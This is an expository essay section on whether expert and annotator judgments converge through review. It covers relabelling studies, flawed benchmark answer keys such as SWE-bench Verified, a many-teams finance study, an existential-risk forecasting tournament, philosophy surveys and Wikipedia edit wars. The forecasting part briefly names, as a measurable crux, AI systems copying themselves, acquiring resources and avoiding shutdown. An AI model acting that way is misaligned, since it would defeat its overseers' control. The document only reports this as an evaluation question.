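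The proof also assumes that the debaters play well, which training would have to achieve, and it relies on human judgments of the smallest claims, where every line of argument ends. A systematic human error in those judgments could pass into the verdict however skilfully the systems argued. The boiler answer would cause little trouble on any of these counts, because the case for it has only a few steps and each can be checked against the statute or the tenant's letter. A plan for running a chemical plant that is safe only if several hundred things all go right is harder, because its defenders would first have to find an argument for it that still holds if a few of those things go wrong.

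## Labels and benchmark answers that were checked again

Prover-estimator debate ends with people judging very small claims, and ordinary data labelling consists of judgments of about the same size. Annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another or whether a customer got what she wanted, and developers use the labels to train and test AI systems. People also write or check the answer keys for benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems. Researchers have rechecked some of these labels and answer keys more carefully. These rechecks are closer to working practice than laboratory experiments are, but they rarely include a control group.

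### Annotators who judged their own labels

In *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences. They judged whether the second sentence was true, false or neither, assuming the first was true. They could give more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all 1,933 labels and explanations, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

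The annotators did not endorse 221 of their own labels, or 11.4%. They withdrew 18% of their "false" labels and 16% of their "true" ones, but only 6% of the more cautious "neither" labels. In one pair, the first sentence says a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as five or six cents, and the second says preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "false" because five cents is not $5, but later rejected that reasoning, since a lowest price doesn't rule out a higher one. Two of the other three annotators accepted the original reasoning.

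The 11.4% is not a retest rate, because the annotators had read their colleagues' explanations and were judging an explanation instead of choosing a label afresh. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also drew the pairs from a collection of sentences on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Nobody labelled the pairs again without the explanations, so we can't tell how many of the 221 were slips the annotators would have caught on any second look and how many came from reading a better argument.

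The second round also let annotators remove labels but not add them, so the number of labels could only fall. The average number of different labels per pair fell from 1.76 to 1.50 when only labels still endorsed by the annotators who gave them counted, and to 1.28 when a label needed the support of at least two of the other three annotators. Some of the discarded labels were plainly wrong, but a pair that deserved a second label and hadn't received one could not gain it.

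Agreement rose as the labels were thinned out. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure that Weber-Genzel and colleagues used, compares the disagreement among annotators with the disagreement we would expect if the same labels had fallen on items at random:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

A high alpha is harder to reach when a label is rare. Suppose two annotators each call 10% of tweets hostile. By chance they would disagree on 18% of tweets (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). If they actually disagree on 9%, alpha is 0.5, although they agree on 91%. If each called half of the tweets hostile, they would disagree on 50% by chance, and the same 9% disagreement would give an alpha of 0.82.

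Alpha was 0.35 for the original labels, 0.50 for the labels that the annotators who gave them still endorsed, and 0.69 for those that the other annotators endorsed. The 0.69 is weak evidence that the annotators had come to see the sentences alike. Annotators usually reject labels that they didn't give themselves, so removing the rejected labels removes disagreements. The 0.50 is more informative because each annotator judged her own labels, though she could see her colleagues' explanations when she did.

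Better evidence is that other people's doubts predicted which labels annotators withdrew. Of the 100 labels with the least support from the other annotators, 47 had been withdrawn by the annotators who gave them, compared with about 15 expected in a random 100. Weber-Genzel and colleagues repeated the test using an earlier study in which 100 crowd workers had labelled each pair. Of the 100 labels that the fewest crowd workers had chosen, 35 had been withdrawn. So three trained people who read the reasons for the labels predicted withdrawals better than 100 people who gave only labels.

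### Agreement that the procedure produces

In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) could check agreed labels against users' own ratings, an outside standard that annotators usually lack. Volunteers brought their own questions to a search assistant, which was really a person typing replies, and rated their satisfaction with each conversation from 0 to 4. Groups of three annotators then read the conversations and tried to rate them as the user would have.

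The annotators disagreed so much that Chu and colleagues had them revise their ratings over several rounds. They first told the annotators that the three ratings differed, then showed them one another's original ratings, and finally had them talk to one another. The table gives the annotators' agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which uses the same scale as alpha. For pairs of conversations that the same user had rated differently, the last column gives the share that the annotators' combined ratings put in the same order as the user's ratings did.

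| Stage | Agreement among annotators (kappa) | Pairs in the user's order |
|---|---|---|
| First ratings | −0.13 | 71% |
| Told that they disagreed | 0.18 | 69% |
| Shown one another's ratings | 0.40 | 68% |
| After discussion | 0.96 | 71% |

The annotators went from below-chance agreement to near unanimity but came no closer to the users' preferences. When the ratings were combined another way, the share of pairs in the right order fell from 77% to 72%. The users' ratings surely contain noise, which limits how well anyone could match them, but that limit was the same at every stage.

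Part of the rise in kappa would have occurred even if the annotators' judgments had not improved. They revised only the conversations on which they disagreed, so any agreement they reached stayed. If three people rated conversations good or bad by tossing coins, all three would agree on 25% of the conversations on average. If they tossed again for the rest, they would agree on 44%, and after one more round on 58%.

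Discussion also tended to lower the ratings. The group was more likely to adopt a lone annotator's rating when it was lower than the other two than when it was higher. Chu and colleagues suggest that the low rater had usually noticed something specific to object to. This resembles the mock juries, in which arguments for one direction were easier to make. When two annotators had given the same first rating and the third a different one, the third still matched the user's own rating in 37% of conversations, compared with 48% for the pair.

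Training can produce agreement in a similar way. In *DELICHESS*, Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026) collected online chats in which small groups discussed chess puzzles. They hired annotators to label what each message did (proposing a move, giving a reason and so on), whether the speaker hedged, and whether a similar message would be useful coming from an AI system that was helping the group. In training, the 12 annotators labelled the same 34 messages, and on average 65.4% of their labels matched a reference set. After they saw the reference and revised their labels, the average rose to 92.3%.

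Zhu and colleagues warn against reading the second figure as independent agreement, because it measures how well people responded to answers they had just seen. They later ran a better test by having 12 of the 107 conversations independently relabelled. The table compares the results, with kappa again correcting for chance.

| Label | Before seeing the reference | After seeing it | Independent relabelling |
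|---|---|---|---|
| What the message does | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Whether the speaker hedges | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Whether it would be useful | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.61 |

The comparison is rough because the messages differ between the columns, but the independent figures are all higher than the untrained ones, which suggests that people learned something from the training. For two of the three labels, though, the independent figures are well below those from people who had seen the answers.

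### Agreement on what the question is

Guidelines can also raise agreement by changing the question until everyone answers the same one. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) studied arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. If someone says she will refuse the COVID vaccine because she wants children one day, she leaves out the premise that the vaccine causes infertility. Three students looked for unstated premises and conclusions in tweets about COVID-19 and immigration. They worked separately through sets of about 40 tweets and met after each set to compare answers and improve the guidelines.

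The students' agreement on whether a tweet left anything out was almost exactly at chance for the first set, with an alpha of 0.018. For the second set, they had to write out the premises and the conclusion, and agreement improved. For the third, the guidelines specified which claims counted as being about COVID-19 or immigration, and alpha reached 0.454. The students had previously disagreed partly because some of them counted general political claims and others didn't. The clearer scope removed that disagreement but did not make the students better at reading tweets.

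Alpha then fell to 0.310 for the fourth set. Pastor and Oostdijk attributed this to one annotator whose work deteriorated in streaks, especially towards the end of a set, and they left that person out of the main project. This explanation doesn't fit well with the close agreement between that annotator and one of the others on the same set (a pairwise kappa of 0.746). The third student must have often disagreed with both. With only 40 tweets, some of the rise and fall may also be due to chance or to differences in how hard the tweets were.

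A stronger test of guidelines is whether people who didn't write them agree when using them. In the main project, five trained annotators labelled 1,482 tweets under guidelines that hardly changed. Alpha on the same yes-or-no question ranged from 0.324 to 0.759 across batches and was 0.516 overall. Pastor and Oostdijk attribute most of the difference to who was on the team. One trio agreed well on both of its batches, while agreement was much lower on batches that included either of the other two annotators.

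The annotators found the task exhausting. Most said the quality of their work dropped after about two hours in a day, so more hours on a batch might not have meant more care.

Two validators then reviewed the labels. They could choose the best existing answer or write their own, and they agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with one another. Pastor and Oostdijk calculate alpha from the original labels only. They don't treat the higher agreement as evidence that the majority was right, because the validators had seen the labels first.

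Pastor and Oostdijk also used the annotators' disagreements in training. They trained one model on majority labels and another on probabilities that reflected how the annotators had split. On 149 tweets held back for testing, the second model found 36 of the 51 with an unstated element and the first found 31. Five tweets is a small difference, and Pastor and Oostdijk acknowledge that the two models also differed in another part of their training. If the result holds up, settling each label by majority before training discards useful information.

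Settling labels by discussion has the same drawback. To build the benchmark in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026) had two psychology professors and two doctoral students label news and Reddit texts over four rounds. Across the rounds, exact agreement on whether a text was stigmatising at all was only 66%. Many disputes concerned texts that discussed stigma without displaying it, and the team added a rule excluding those. They then discussed every remaining disagreement until they settled on one label. The finished benchmark shows 470 definite answers, although the experts had disagreed on about a third of them.

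### Answer keys for code

Answer keys in programming and mathematics should be easier to check, because a program either works or it doesn't. The best-documented case is SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI systems fix bugs and add features in real open-source Python projects. A solution counts as correct if it passes the tests that the project's developers wrote for the original fix. The developers didn't write those tests to judge other people's solutions, and some of the tests reject fixes that work.

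In 2024, OpenAI paid 93 software developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench problems. Three developers reviewed each problem, and it was excluded if any of them raised a serious objection. About 68% were excluded. OpenAI published 500 of the remaining problems as SWE-bench Verified, which became the usual measure of AI coding ability.

In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of those 500 problems and found that at least 82 (59.4%) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Most of these tests required a particular way of writing the code, and others checked for behaviour missing from the task description. The three developers who had reviewed each problem had missed these flaws.

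The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it had picked from those that models often failed. Flawed problems are overrepresented in such a sample. For example, if 50 of the 500 problems were impossible to pass fairly and a model solved 90% of the sound ones, it would fail 45 sound problems and all 50 flawed ones. Flawed problems would then make up 53% of its failures but only 10% of the set. The audit found 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% of the 500 are flawed, but it provides no estimate for the 362 that OpenAI didn't examine.

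Checking the problems that models fail is an efficient way to find errors, especially as models improve, because a larger share of their failures then comes from broken problems. But an auditor who examines only failures will find tests that reject good solutions and miss tests that accept bad ones. Correcting the errors found this way can only raise the models' scores, which is process drift in the audit itself, even if every correction is right.

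OpenAI recommended a newer and harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. In July 2026, about five months later, it retracted the recommendation.

### Whether later audits find fewer errors

If an answer key has 100 errors and each audit catches 60% of those that remain, three successive audits will find 60, 24 and about 10. A falling count like this would be good evidence that the key was converging, but only if the auditors looked equally hard for the same kinds of error each time. Auditors of well-known benchmarks have not done that.

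When the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in 2024, second reviews of a random sample suggested that about one problem in twenty needed correction. The corrected version that Epoch published in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and the hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. The two figures may not count the same kinds of error, but the 2024 reviews were still a poor guide to how many problems had errors. Reviewers of a problem this hard may follow a mistaken solution without noticing the mistake, and a second reviewer with the same few hours is likely to miss it too.

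Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of 2,500 expert-level questions from many fields. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI systems for science, estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers it studied conflicted with published evidence. The benchmark's makers later had experts review questions in biology, chemistry and health, and estimated the rate of disagreement at about 18%. The two reviews used different experts, questions and standards, so the lower rate doesn't show that errors were becoming rarer.

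FutureHouse also pointed out that the original reviewers didn't have to verify a question's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. One of its examples is the question of which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The answer key lists oganesson. Physicists have only made a few atoms of it, each lasting about a millisecond. Chemists can reasonably object that it is probably a solid and might not behave like a noble gas. This dispute is about the wording of the question, so no experiment on oganesson would settle whether it counts.

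A benchmark's owner can estimate how many errors remain by having two teams check the same problems without seeing each other's lists. Suppose one team finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 errors are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's errors, so if it found half of all errors, there are about 60 in total. The two lists contain 50 different errors, so about 10 remain. The estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see, as is probably the case in research mathematics.

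### Why some corrections last

A correction to an answer key tends to last when the person who found the error can show it to others. If a test rejects a fix that plainly works, anyone can run the fix against the test and see the error. The test is judged sound until someone produces such a fix, and flawed from then on, much as Putnam's procedure for deciding whether a program will ever stop changes its answer at most once. Keys of this kind can be expected to settle slowly, and at any given moment to contain errors that nobody has found.

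Discussion doesn't reliably lead people to the right answer if they can't check it themselves, even when it could be checked by other means. In Zhu and colleagues' study, chess players each chose one of five moves, discussed the puzzle in their group and chose again. A chess program scored the choices, but the players couldn't consult it. Average scores improved in 157 of the 321 discussions and got worse in 114. In 60 cases, at least one player started with the best move but the group's most common final choice was a different one. In 52 cases, the best move went from a minority choice to the most common one. The losses in score were smaller than the gains, however. Benchmark reviewers who can't verify an answer in the time they have are in much the same position as these players.

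The labels from the chess conversations show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Annotators agreed most on hedging, which they identified by looking for words such as "maybe" or "I think". An annotator who misses one of these words will accept the correction when someone points it out. Annotators agreed least on whether a message would be useful from an AI system, because there are no such words to look for.

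An experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, covered both kinds of question in programming. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 code changes that AI systems had written to solve problems in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would not have accepted about half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. An audit of failed problems can't reveal these errors, because the changes passed.

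METR also had the maintainers review 47 of the original human-written changes, all of which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore measured the AI systems' acceptance rates against 68% rather than 100%, so that maintainers' disagreements about good human work would not count against the AI systems. The finding of about one half already includes this adjustment.

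The rejected third of the human changes gives a rough estimate of how much expert verdicts on the same code can change when nobody has found a mistake in it. It isn't a pure retest rate, because the reviewers weren't necessarily the people who had originally accepted the code, and a project's standards can change over the years. Maintainers gave different kinds of reasons for rejecting AI-written code. Some changes did not fix the bug or broke something else, which a new test could demonstrate to any other maintainer. Others worked but were badly written by the project's standards, and a different maintainer, or the same one in another year, might well have accepted them.

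## Experts followed over months and years

The maintainers who reviewed old code for METR weren't necessarily the people who had first accepted it, so their disagreement can't show how one expert's judgment changes over time. A few projects have returned to the same experts, or the same text, over months or years, but their results are harder to interpret than laboratory results. They don't randomly assign experts to think for longer, the people who stay to the end may differ from those who leave, and new events can change experts' minds when further thought alone would not have.

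### Research teams with the same data

Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Standard Errors*, studied how much researchers' estimates differ when they test the same hypotheses on the same data, and whether feedback brings the estimates closer together. In January 2021, 164 teams of finance researchers received the same six hypotheses and 720 million trade records, covering 17 years of trading in futures on a European share index. Each hypothesis held that some feature of the market, such as its efficiency or the share of trading that brokers did for clients, had not changed over time. The teams chose their own methods and estimated the average change per year in each feature.

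A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another. These teams all analysed the same sample, so their estimates differed because they made different analytical choices. Menkveld and colleagues call this variation the non-standard error and measure it by the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the estimates. The teams reported estimates at four stages.

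| Stage | Dates in 2021 | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 January to 23 March | The data and the hypotheses |
| 2 | 10 to 28 May | Comments from two anonymous evaluators |
| 3 | 31 May to 18 June | The five papers that evaluators had rated highest, without the authors' names |
| 4 | 20 to 28 June | Freedom to report any final estimate, even one the team had no code for |

At the first stage, the median team estimated that market efficiency had fallen by 1.1% a year, but the middle half of the estimates spanned 6.7 percentage points. Estimates of the change in clients' share of trading also varied, with a spread of 1.2 points around a median of −3.3%, even though every record stated whether the trade was for a client.

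Averaged over the six hypotheses, the interquartile range fell by 47.2% by the last stage, from 7.2 points to about 3.8. The band that holds the middle 80% of estimates shrank by 68.2%, from 56.3 points to about 18. Extreme estimates therefore moved much closer to the rest, but about half of the disagreement among more typical teams remained. The middle band narrowed at every stage, but only the total change was statistically significant.

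Some of the disagreement was about what the question meant. In an efficient market, prices move like a random walk, which researchers can test by comparing price movements over short and long intervals. When Menkveld and colleagues compared seconds with minutes, almost every analysis showed efficiency falling. When they compared days with months, about half showed it rising. According to the theorem on merging opinions, people who see the same evidence will come to agree, but these teams were using the same evidence to answer slightly different questions, and they could not have learned which interval the hypothesis meant by taking more care.

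Other choices were conventions that a team might not have noticed making. For example, about 21% of teams reported a growing loss as a positive change, because the number got larger, and 79% reported it as a negative change, because things got worse.

Some methods were unsuitable. If a quantity doubles one day and halves the next, it ends where it started, but its average daily change is +25%. Multiplying that by 250 trading days gives growth of 6,250% a year. Menkveld and colleagues show that one way of calculating trends gave a median of −23,000% a year from daily data and −4.56% from yearly data. A reviewer can spot such a result at once, which probably explains why the extremes shrank fastest.

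Only four of the 168 teams dropped out, partly because the organisers had promised co-authorship to those who completed every stage. But no team revised its work without feedback, so the project can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of having more time. Teams could also copy methods in the later stages, and if they all adopted the method of the same five papers, the spread would shrink whether or not that method was the best one.

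*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) shows that copying can greatly reduce disagreement. The study repeated the first three stages with 150 AI agents, all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which analysed trading in an American share fund. Comments from AI reviewers left the spread almost unchanged, although 42% of the agents switched to a different measure. After the agents had read the five top-rated reports, the spread fell by 80% to 99% among those that converged on the same kind of measure. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to counting shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the agents had switched because they judged one measure better, most of the switching would have gone in one direction.

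This shows that a stage like the third can produce agreement without better analysis. The human teams may not have been imitating each other, though, because AI agents may copy more readily than professors do. Giving the five papers to only half of the human teams would have shown how much the papers mattered.

The teams also expected more agreement than there was. The organisers asked each team to predict the spread of estimates and paid some of them $300 if they came close. On average, the predictions were 71.7% too low. A researcher who wrongly believes that most colleagues would get the same answer has little reason to look for the choices that produced her own result.

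Menkveld and colleagues changed their conclusions during review. The first version, circulated as Menkveld (2021), reported that the spread of estimates depended only weakly on the quality of the work. One team had estimated a change of −6,275,383% a year for one hypothesis, and that alone raised the standard deviation of the estimates from 245% to 490,024%. After comments from reviewers and seminar audiences, Menkveld and colleagues switched to measures that a few such numbers can't distort. They then found that the spread was about a third narrower when paper ratings were one standard deviation higher.

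### Forecasters who disagreed about extinction

The finance teams had data on the trends they were estimating, but people who forecast human extinction have no past cases to count, so they must rely much more on general arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a contest among 169 such forecasters from June to October 2022. They included 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

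Participants first forecast alone, then argued in teams. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. A prize for correctly forecasting extinction could never be collected, so on the longest-range questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers.

Astral Codex Ten's blog commentary *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the design was meant to combine the experts' knowledge of the subjects with the superforecasters' skill at prediction, so that the two groups would converge on good estimates. They did not converge, and four months of argument moved neither group much. At the end, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

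One possible explanation was that the two groups had not engaged closely enough with each other's arguments on AI. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people with sharply different views worked together to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

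When researchers pick people for their extreme answers, some of the extremity is usually chance, so second answers tend to be more moderate even if nobody has changed their mind. These forecasts barely narrowed despite that tendency, so the participants' views were probably stable, at least over two months. But with 22 participants chosen because they disagreed, the study is weak evidence of how a typical expert would respond.

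The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute estimated that learning the answer to a top crux would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Most of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030.

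The sceptics gave more weight to how rarely such catastrophes have happened and expected great changes to take a long time. The concerned group gave more weight to arguments about what systems more capable than people might do, though no such system had existed. These are starting points for judging any unprecedented event, and exchanging arguments about AI doesn't easily shift them. Under the theorem of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, people who share a starting point always end in agreement, but these two groups did not share one.

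The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) points out that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe in that time. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. Part of the disagreement about 2100 was therefore about timing. But this question also covered a wider range of bad outcomes, so the smaller gap doesn't show how much of the disagreement timing explains.

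By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions had resolved. Overall, experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved on three tests.

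| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts had given each result between two and three and a half times the probability that the superforecasters had. The three results are far from independent, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them. Someone who had trusted both groups equally on AI progress should now favour the experts, but probably by odds nearer those from a single result than the 17 to 1 or so that three independent results would justify.

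Even a clear win on these tests would not settle the argument about extinction, because a person could have predicted rapid progress and still expected people to keep control of the systems. Overall, the two groups were equally accurate. The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the same forecasters gave different answers today, we couldn't tell whether further reflection or the AI progress since then had changed their minds.

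### Philosophers eleven years apart

News events matter less to most questions in philosophy, so they are less likely to explain changes in philosophers' answers. The PhilPapers Survey put 30 such questions to academic philosophers in 2009, including whether God exists and whether one should divert the runaway trolley. In 2020 the organisers repeated those questions and added 70 new ones. Some philosophers answered both surveys, and PhilPeople, the website that hosts the results, compares their answers.

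It reports changes as swings. Suppose 50% of people choose view A, 30% choose view B, and the rest are undecided or choose neither. The average is 40%, so A has a relative strength of 10 points and B of −10. If A later rises to 54% and B stays the same, the average is 42% and A's relative strength is 12, a swing of 2 points towards A. This keeps a general fall in indecision from looking like a shift towards every view.

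Most swings among those who answered twice were below 2 points. The table gives some of the largest and the share of all 2020 respondents who held each view.

| View | Swing, 2009 to 2020 | Share in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| One should not divert the trolley | +5.9 | 13% |
| The standard for "knowing" something is the same in every context | −5.4 | 26% |
| The correct logic is a non-classical one | +4.8 | 26% |
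| Moral judgments do not express beliefs | +4.2 | 21% |
| People have no free will | −4.0 | 11% |

All five were minority views, so philosophers came closer to agreement as two of them lost support and moved further apart as the other three gained it. Of the three main ethical theories, virtue ethics gained 4.4 points and consequentialism lost 4.0, and in 2020 each of the three still had the support of about a third of respondents. Over eleven years, these philosophers did not generally move towards agreement.

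The largest swing may be partly an effect of the survey itself. In 2020 the organisers added a question about pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. Among respondents who would not push him, 67% of those who saw the bridge case first would divert the trolley, compared with 84% of those who saw it afterwards. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found the same order effect. If half of the returning philosophers saw the bridge case first, the effect would account for roughly four or five points of the 5.9-point swing against diverting the trolley.

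A swing is a net figure in which opposite changes cancel out, so the swings could be small even if philosophers had switched sides as often as people did in the earlier study of sacrificial dilemmas. Publishing the share of individuals who changed their answer to each question would show how often philosophers switched. Asking a few hundred philosophers the same questions twice within a month would provide a retest rate to compare that share with.

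The balance of opinion in a profession can also shift without its members changing their minds. Between the two surveys, philosophers who answered twice moved away from the view that some knowledge doesn't depend on experience, while the other respondents from comparable departments moved towards it. Younger philosophers who had not taken the first survey account for much of the difference. If a field converges in this way, the agreement comes from recruitment and retirement, and we learn little about how long reflection affects a person's views.

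The philosophers who answered the survey were volunteers. In 2020, 27% of those at comparable departments completed it, and those who took part in both years may care more about these questions than their colleagues do, or hold firmer opinions. The follow-up to America in One Room had a control group that had not deliberated, but the philosophers' survey had none, because researchers could not ask a matched group to stop thinking about philosophy for eleven years.

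### Wikipedia articles that settle and those that don't

Wikipedia saves every version of every article, so researchers can follow a disputed text through its whole history. Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012) studied the English edition as it stood in January 2010 in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*. They excluded articles that were very short or had fewer than 100 edits, which left more than 220,000. They looked for reverts, where an editor undoes someone else's change by restoring an earlier version exactly, and counted only pairs of editors who had reverted each other.

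Each pair adds to the article's controversy score the number of edits its less active member has made to the article. If one editor has made 300 edits and the other 40, the pair adds 40. A vandal with two edits therefore adds almost nothing. Yasseri and colleagues leave out the most active pair, so that a private feud can't dominate, and multiply the total by the number of editors who have taken part in mutual reverts. If the remaining pairs add up to 400 and ten editors are involved, the score is 4,000. They treated articles scoring above 1,000 as disputed and found about 12,000 of them. Fewer than 100 scored above a million. Nearly 99% of articles in the English edition had developed without serious conflict.

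The score can only rise, so on a graph it climbs steeply during an edit war and stays flat during peace. Yasseri and colleagues found three long-run patterns. In most disputed articles, a single war ends in a version that editors then polish, as with the article on the bombing of Dresden, according to *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024). Others, such as the article on Japan, alternate between peace and conflict. In a few hundred, including the one on anarchism, editors never reach a lasting agreement.

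*Value production in a collaborative environment* (2012) explains the difference by comparing how quickly editors settle disputes with how often new editors and new events start them. If a dispute takes two months to settle and a new one arises every two years, the article is peaceful most of the time. If a new one arises every fortnight, disputes start faster than editors can settle them. *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (2014) gives Barack Obama's article as an example of an edit war without end. As a sitting president, he gave editors new material almost daily.

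An article that cycles between peace and war is therefore not necessarily oscillating. Japan changed between 2005 and 2010, so the editors of its article had new facts to judge. Yasseri and colleagues distinguish disputes set off by outside events from those that arise among the editors. For articles whose subjects rarely change, such as biographies of people long dead, they track conflict by the number of edits instead of by date. These articles are a better place to look for true oscillation, because editors who reopen a dispute usually have the same facts as before.

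It is also hard to tell why a Wikipedia article has stopped changing. Wikipedia limits how often an editor may revert an article in a day, and its administrators can lock pages and ban people. Yasseri and colleagues found that a small number of editors fight most of the edit wars, so an article might go quiet because two of them left. Edits also come in bursts with long gaps between them, so a quiet month is weak evidence that a dispute is over. The edit history shows when a text stopped changing, but not whether the losing side was persuaded, outvoted or tired, or whether the surviving version is accurate.

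Wikipedia's language editions offer a partial check, because each has its own community of editors writing about many of the same subjects. The communities fight over different things. Football is heavily disputed only in the Spanish edition, while the ten most disputed articles included one on Scientology in German and one on unidentified flying objects in French. Researchers could compare the versions each community settled on for a historical event that caused edit wars in several languages. If the accounts agreed on the disputed points, the editors' shared evidence would be a likely reason. If each edition had settled firmly on a different account, the outcome would depend on who did the editing and which sources they could read.
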